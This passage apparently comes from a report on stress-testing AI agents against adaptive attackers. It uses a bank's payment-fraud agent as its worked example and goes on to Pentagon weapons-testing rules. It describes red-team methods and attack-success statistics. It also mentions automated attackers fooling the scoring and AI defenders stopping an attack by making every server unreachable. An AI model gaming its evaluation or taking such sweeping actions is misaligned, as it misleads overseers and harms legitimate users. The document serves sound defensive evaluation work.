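The bank next runs the agent on 2,000 past frauds and 50,000 honest payments, all more recent than the agent's training data. The agent misses 80 of the frauds (4 percent) and wrongly stops 500 of the honest payments (1 percent). The bank needs these figures as a baseline to tell how much more fraud the agent misses when fraudsters adapt, and whether a later repair wrongly stops more honest payments. They don't predict the bank's losses to fraudsters who adapt.

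Testers should also run the same cases without the agent's special defences. Otherwise they may credit the defences with resistance that comes from the model itself, as a tester could have done with GPT-5 Mini.

### Let attackers adapt

The bank now freezes the agent's design and makes a working copy that handles fake money. It invites people to attack the copy and also runs automated attackers against it. Both kinds of attacker see how the copy responds to each attempt and can adjust the next one. Each task is to move at least £2,000 out of a particular kind of account, such as a pensioner's savings or a builder's business account. Attackers may use the phone line as well as the payment form.

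A person has to check the automated attacker's recorded successes by hand, because the attacker can learn to fool the scoring instead of the agent. For example, if a test copy of a bank's payment system marks a payment as released but the bank's other systems would have rejected it, the attack has not succeeded.

### Hold back some tasks and attackers

An attack may work only on the tasks its author practised on. The bank therefore writes 100 tasks, lets the attackers practise on 60 and counts only their results on the other 40.

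Developers can make a similar mistake by fitting the defence to the attackers they have seen. If they fix everything one team found and then have the same team repeat its attacks, the agent will do well whether or not it has become harder to beat. The bank therefore keeps a second team away from the developers until it has a final score.

Held-back tasks work only once. After the developers study the results and change the agent, those 40 tasks become practice material, so the next round needs new ones. A bank that pays for only one set will be reusing it within months.

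### Report success against budget

A single success rate doesn't show how hard the attackers tried, so the bank reports results at several attack budgets. It also repeats its old attacks as many times as the adaptive attackers are allowed to try.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks beaten by old attacks | Tasks beaten by adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| 10 | 3 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
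| 100 | 4 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Comparing one try of an old attack with 100 tries of an adaptive one would suggest that adaptation added 20 successes, but two of those come from repetition alone. The final success rate is 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way because there are only 40 tasks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

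$$P(\text{success within }k\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1 percent of the time succeeds within 10 attempts about 10 percent of the time, and within 100 attempts about 63 percent of the time.

In practice the formula fails because some cases are much harder than others. Adaptive attackers beat a tenth of the bank's tasks on the first attempt, so the formula predicts that they would beat practically all of them within 100 attempts, but they beat only 22. In CAISI's results, the success rate rose from 57 percent for one try to 80 percent after 25, when independent attempts would have reached almost 100 percent.

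The next table shows three ways an attack could average a 1 percent success rate, and what each means for an attacker with 100 attempts.

| Where the 1 percent comes from | All 100 attempts on one customer | One attempt on each of 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer is equally hard to defraud | 63% | 63% |
| One customer in 10 has a 10% risk per attempt, the rest none | 10% | 63% |
| One customer in 100 always falls victim, the rest never | 1% | 63% |

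Uneven difficulty across customers protects the typical customer from a persistent attacker, but it doesn't protect the bank from an attacker who tries each customer once. That attacker can also return to any customer where the attack worked. A bank should therefore report the success rates for both repeated attempts on one customer and single attempts across many customers. A test that only measures repeated attempts on the same task will miss the second rate.

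The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and that chance rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failed attempt. The chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is then more than 99 percent.

### When every attack fails

The bank also set a harder kind of task, which was to move more than £50,000 in one payment. Nobody succeeded in 300 attempts. That doesn't mean the success rate is zero, since a run of 300 failures is quite likely if the true rate is small. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time. For *n* independent attempts it solves

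$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 attempts, the limit is 1 percent. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To be equally confident that this 100-attempt risk is below 5 percent, the bank would need to see about 5,800 failed attempts in a row.

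The attempts may also not be independent. If five testers made 60 attempts each and each kept varying a single idea, the bank has in effect watched only five attackers fail. Solving the equation exactly for *n* = 5 gives a limit of 45 percent, so nearly half of all such testers might succeed.

The limit applies only to attackers like those who took part. A hundred thousand failures by ordinary contractors would set no limit on how well a specialist who had studied this agent for a year could do.

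### A strong defence or a weak attacker

An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the attackers were weak. Weaker automated attackers have scored 0 percent against models that a better-trained attacker often beat.

The bank can check how good its testers are by having them also attack a copy of the agent in which it has planted ten faults, without telling them where the faults are. One fault, for example, makes the agent trust any payee whose name appears in an earlier invoice. The testers' failure to break the real agent is some evidence that it is secure if they find nine of the ten planted faults, but very little if they find only two. However, the bank can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of, so even finding nine doesn't show that the testers would notice an unfamiliar kind.

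Another check is to give the attackers more time, more computing power and the design documents. If their success rate jumps when they get the documents, the system was relying on secrecy, and a leak would remove that protection. A success rate that stays flat as time and computing power increase is encouraging but not conclusive. One of the Go attackers barely improved for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a working strategy.

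Two teams working separately can also give a rough count of the weaknesses that neither has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose team A finds 12 ways to beat the agent and team B finds 10, of which 6 are also on team A's list. Team B found half of team A's list, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which would make the total about 20. The teams know of 16 between them, so roughly four remain. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

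### Let defenders respond

So far the attackers have faced an agent that nobody was watching, but a real bank has a fraud team that can freeze accounts, change the rules and phone customers. The bank gives a new group of attackers 40 new tasks of the same kind and lets its fraud team work as usual. The team freezes an account as soon as the agent refuses a payment from it. The attackers beat 4 of the 40 tasks with one attempt each, 7 within 10 attempts and 8 within 100.

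Freezing an account after a refused payment made no difference to an attacker's first attempt but a large difference to repeated attempts. It also locks out honest customers who have a payment refused. The test has to count these customers, or the fraud team could win by freezing everyone, much as the AI defenders in one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercises stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. Attackers may also start making bad payments on purpose to lock a rival out of its account.

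Staff who know that a test is under way will be unusually alert, so some of the attacks should come without warning, at night or on a weekend. A few managers must know about the test in advance so that nobody calls the police.

### Repeat after changes

The developers repair the agent, and all 22 attacks that worked in the first round now fail. A fresh team then tries 40 new tasks against the repaired agent, again without the fraud team. The fresh team succeeds at 14 of them within 100 attempts per task.

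The fall from 22 to 14 is probably progress, but a gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the repair had achieved nothing. The result of replaying the old attacks looks far more impressive, but it is much weaker evidence of progress, since KataGo's networks also learned to resist known attackers and then lost to retrained ones.

A new version of the agent is an obvious reason to test again. Less obvious reasons are that the supplier has updated its language model, the bank has added a new kind of payment, or the fraud team has seen a trick that no tester used. The bank can rerun the static test and the old exploits within hours of any of these changes. It can run the full adaptive test after larger changes and also at fixed intervals, because opponents may change their methods without any sign.

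### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Result for the payment agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | £38,000 taken from one customer | Testers may have missed something worse |
| Cost to break | About £1,500 per success | Assumes the attacker wants money |
| Time until a new exploit | 20 days | Depends on who is looking |
| Time to repair | 3 days | The bank can't repair what it hasn't noticed |
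| Loss after displacement | Unknown before release | Difficult to measure even in use |

Testers should judge a system by its worst-case performance when a single failure would be intolerable, such as a weapon attacking its own side. For a bank, the worst case alone is a poor guide, because a rare large loss may matter less than thousands of small ones.

Cost to break depends on how sensibly the attacker behaves. Suppose a stolen log-in costs £150, the fraud team freezes it after one refused payment, and each success brings in £2,000. An attacker who makes up to ten attempts at each of 40 tasks succeeds at 7 and earns £14,000, but spends £49,500 on the failed tasks alone. An attacker who makes only one attempt at each task spends £6,000 and earns £8,000. Only the second attacker makes a profit, at a cost of £1,500 per success. With one fewer success he would have broken even, so 40 tasks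 are too few to establish whether the attack is profitable. Neither calculation applies to an attacker who wants to embarrass the bank and doesn't mind losing money.

The two times are most useful together. If attackers need *T* days to find each new exploit and the bank needs *R* days to repair it, the agent is exposed for this share of the time:

$$\frac{R}{T+R}$$

With *T* at 20 days and *R* at 3, the share is 13 percent. Making the agent twice as hard to beat would raise *T* to 40 days and cut the share to 7 percent. Halving the repair time would have the same effect and may well be cheaper. This assumes that attackers start looking for the next exploit only after the bank has closed the last one. Repair would be less valuable if attackers kept several exploits in reserve. Only *T* matters in a contest that ends before anyone can make a repair.

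Loss after displacement is closest to what the bank cares about, but it can mislead even in a careful trial. Suppose the bank loses £1.2 million a month and gives the agent to a random half of its customers. Losses among those customers fall from £600,000 to £400,000, while losses among the rest rise from £600,000 to £800,000. The total hasn't changed, because the fraudsters have moved to the customers without the agent, but a standard comparison of the two halves would suggest that the agent cuts fraud by half. The bank should watch total losses over time, and if possible losses at other banks too.

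### Cost, secrecy and the case for static tests

Adaptive testing is expensive, so it helps to screen products with static tests first. Suppose the bank is choosing between ten suppliers, and a static test costs £500 per product while an adaptive one costs £60,000. Adaptive tests of all ten would cost £600,000. Static tests of all ten, followed by adaptive tests of the best three, would cost £185,000. A product that fails against old attacks usually fails against adaptive attackers too, so the bank loses little by rejecting the worst performers early.

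The static test may rank the products in the wrong order, as it did with some of the defences for web agents. For another £60,000, the bank can check for this by also testing one rejected product, chosen at random. If that product beats the three finalists, the bank should not trust its static ranking.

Static tests have other uses that adaptive tests cannot replace. Anyone can repeat them exactly, so they allow fair comparisons between products and between years. They catch old weaknesses that return when developers change something else. They also suit testing how the agent handles honest customers, who are not trying to beat it.

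A bank that publishes only a score gives outsiders no way to judge that score. But publishing a working exploit helps criminals, and the held-back tasks are no longer useful for testing once they are public. The bank can instead release the threat model, the budgets, the number and type of attackers, and the success rate at each budget without revealing how any attack works.

A defence should be tested both against attackers who know how it works and against attackers who don't, to measure how much it depends on secrecy. In one test of the MELON defence, giving attackers full knowledge of how it worked raised their success rate from 76 to 95 percent. Secrecy had provided that difference in protection, and a leak would remove it. A bank that reports only the 76 percent figure is assuming that the details of its defence will not leak.

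### Developers' in-house attackers

Companies that build AI models have begun to automate the attacker's role. OpenAI, for example, used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. An in-house automated attacker is well suited to the practice rounds because it can work on every new version of a model, day and night, with better access than any outsider would get.

An attacker that the developer built and used to train the model is a poor choice for the final evaluation. Training on an attacker's output fits the model to that attacker, and the model and the attacker may share blind spots because the same company built both. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did much better against GPT-Red than on an outside benchmark. The developer also decides how long to train the attacker and which results to publish.

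A bank buying a system can ask whether the developer trained its attacker further after the last change to the model, and how the attacker's success rate rose with the number of attempts. The bank would still have to test its own system, because the developer's tests did not include phone calls to the bank's staff.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Official rules for some weapons already require much of this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that choose their own targets and those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Testing must provide enough confidence that these weapons will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys, cyberattacks and tampering with suppliers as possible causes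 of failure. Like the bank's measure of harm, it does not treat doing nothing as a way to reduce failures.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. After release, officials must watch for changes that call for more testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example because of machine learning.

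A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if officials now expect enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. This rule is useful because it makes officials reconsider the opponent as well as the design. But the directive does not require a new senior review when an unmodified weapon faces a new countermeasure, though the countermeasure may still lead to more testing.

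But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, what attack budget to use, or who should play the enemy. It leaves the standards and thresholds to other officials. To apply the phrase "realistic and practicable", someone must also judge what an enemy could do, and that judgement can be wrong, as it was in the requirements for Skydio's X2 drone. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons.

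### How the Pentagon applies the directive

Weapons that choose their own targets generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that the testing was good enough, though the separate duty to test remains. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists an enacted measure that requires the department to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reason.

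Almost nothing about these reviews is public. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), from the news site DefenseScoop, described months of questions about how the department was carrying out the revised policy. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders therefore can't tell how often testers have used attackers who adapt, or whether any weapon has failed because of them.

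The directive's 2023 requirements may also have changed. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The memorandum calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing, but Senator Ruben Gallego fears that faster adoption will crowd out the testing. In a letter to the defense secretary, he warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict or end the use of its bases (Gallego, 2026). Ordinary weapons tests miss this kind of changed objective, because the enemy gains when the weapon fires successfully at the wrong target.

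There is also a case for testing quickly. In Ukraine, countermeasures changed within months or even weeks, so a weapon that spent two years in testing could face an enemy unlike the one its testers had imagined. A short adaptive test that the military repeats often would be safer than a long one that it runs once, but there is a risk that the military will shorten the test and not repeat it.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An enemy who could mislead planning software might not need to deceive any weapon.

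### Military cyber tests and test ranges

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's rules for cyber testing and describes the procedure in more detail. The rules took effect on February 25 and cover all of the department's systems, with or without AI, from early prototypes to modified equipment already in service.

The manual calls for a "test-fix-test approach" throughout a system's life. Both the contractor and the government test, and their test teams must be independent of the system's developers. The teams use real attackers' methods against the system's defences to try to disrupt its mission, with links that are slow, intermittent or cut off. They measure whether the system can prevent, detect and contain an attack, and recover in time to finish its mission. They must test before every decision to authorise the system for use.

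Two features of these tests could make the attackers weaker than real ones. Their methods draw on current intelligence and earlier test results, which favours attacks that somebody has already seen. The manual also tells attackers and defenders to cooperate to make the best use of limited test time. Cooperation helps developers find and fix faults quickly, but the results don't show how long defenders working alone would have taken to notice an attack. The manual still requires operational testing in addition to these tests.

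The department already has cyber test ranges. For AI, the June memorandum orders a plan for computing facilities that should include a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. It also calls for partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. The 2026 defence act separately requires the department to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

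Standard methods for testing national security AI were due by October 3, 2026. The memorandum sends them to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain secret. The methods would also need to fill a gap in the memorandum's definitions. It defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, which is roughly what Excalibur's 97 percent measured. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. A system could meet that definition by performing well on average across circumstances testers picked, and still fail in the one an enemy would choose.
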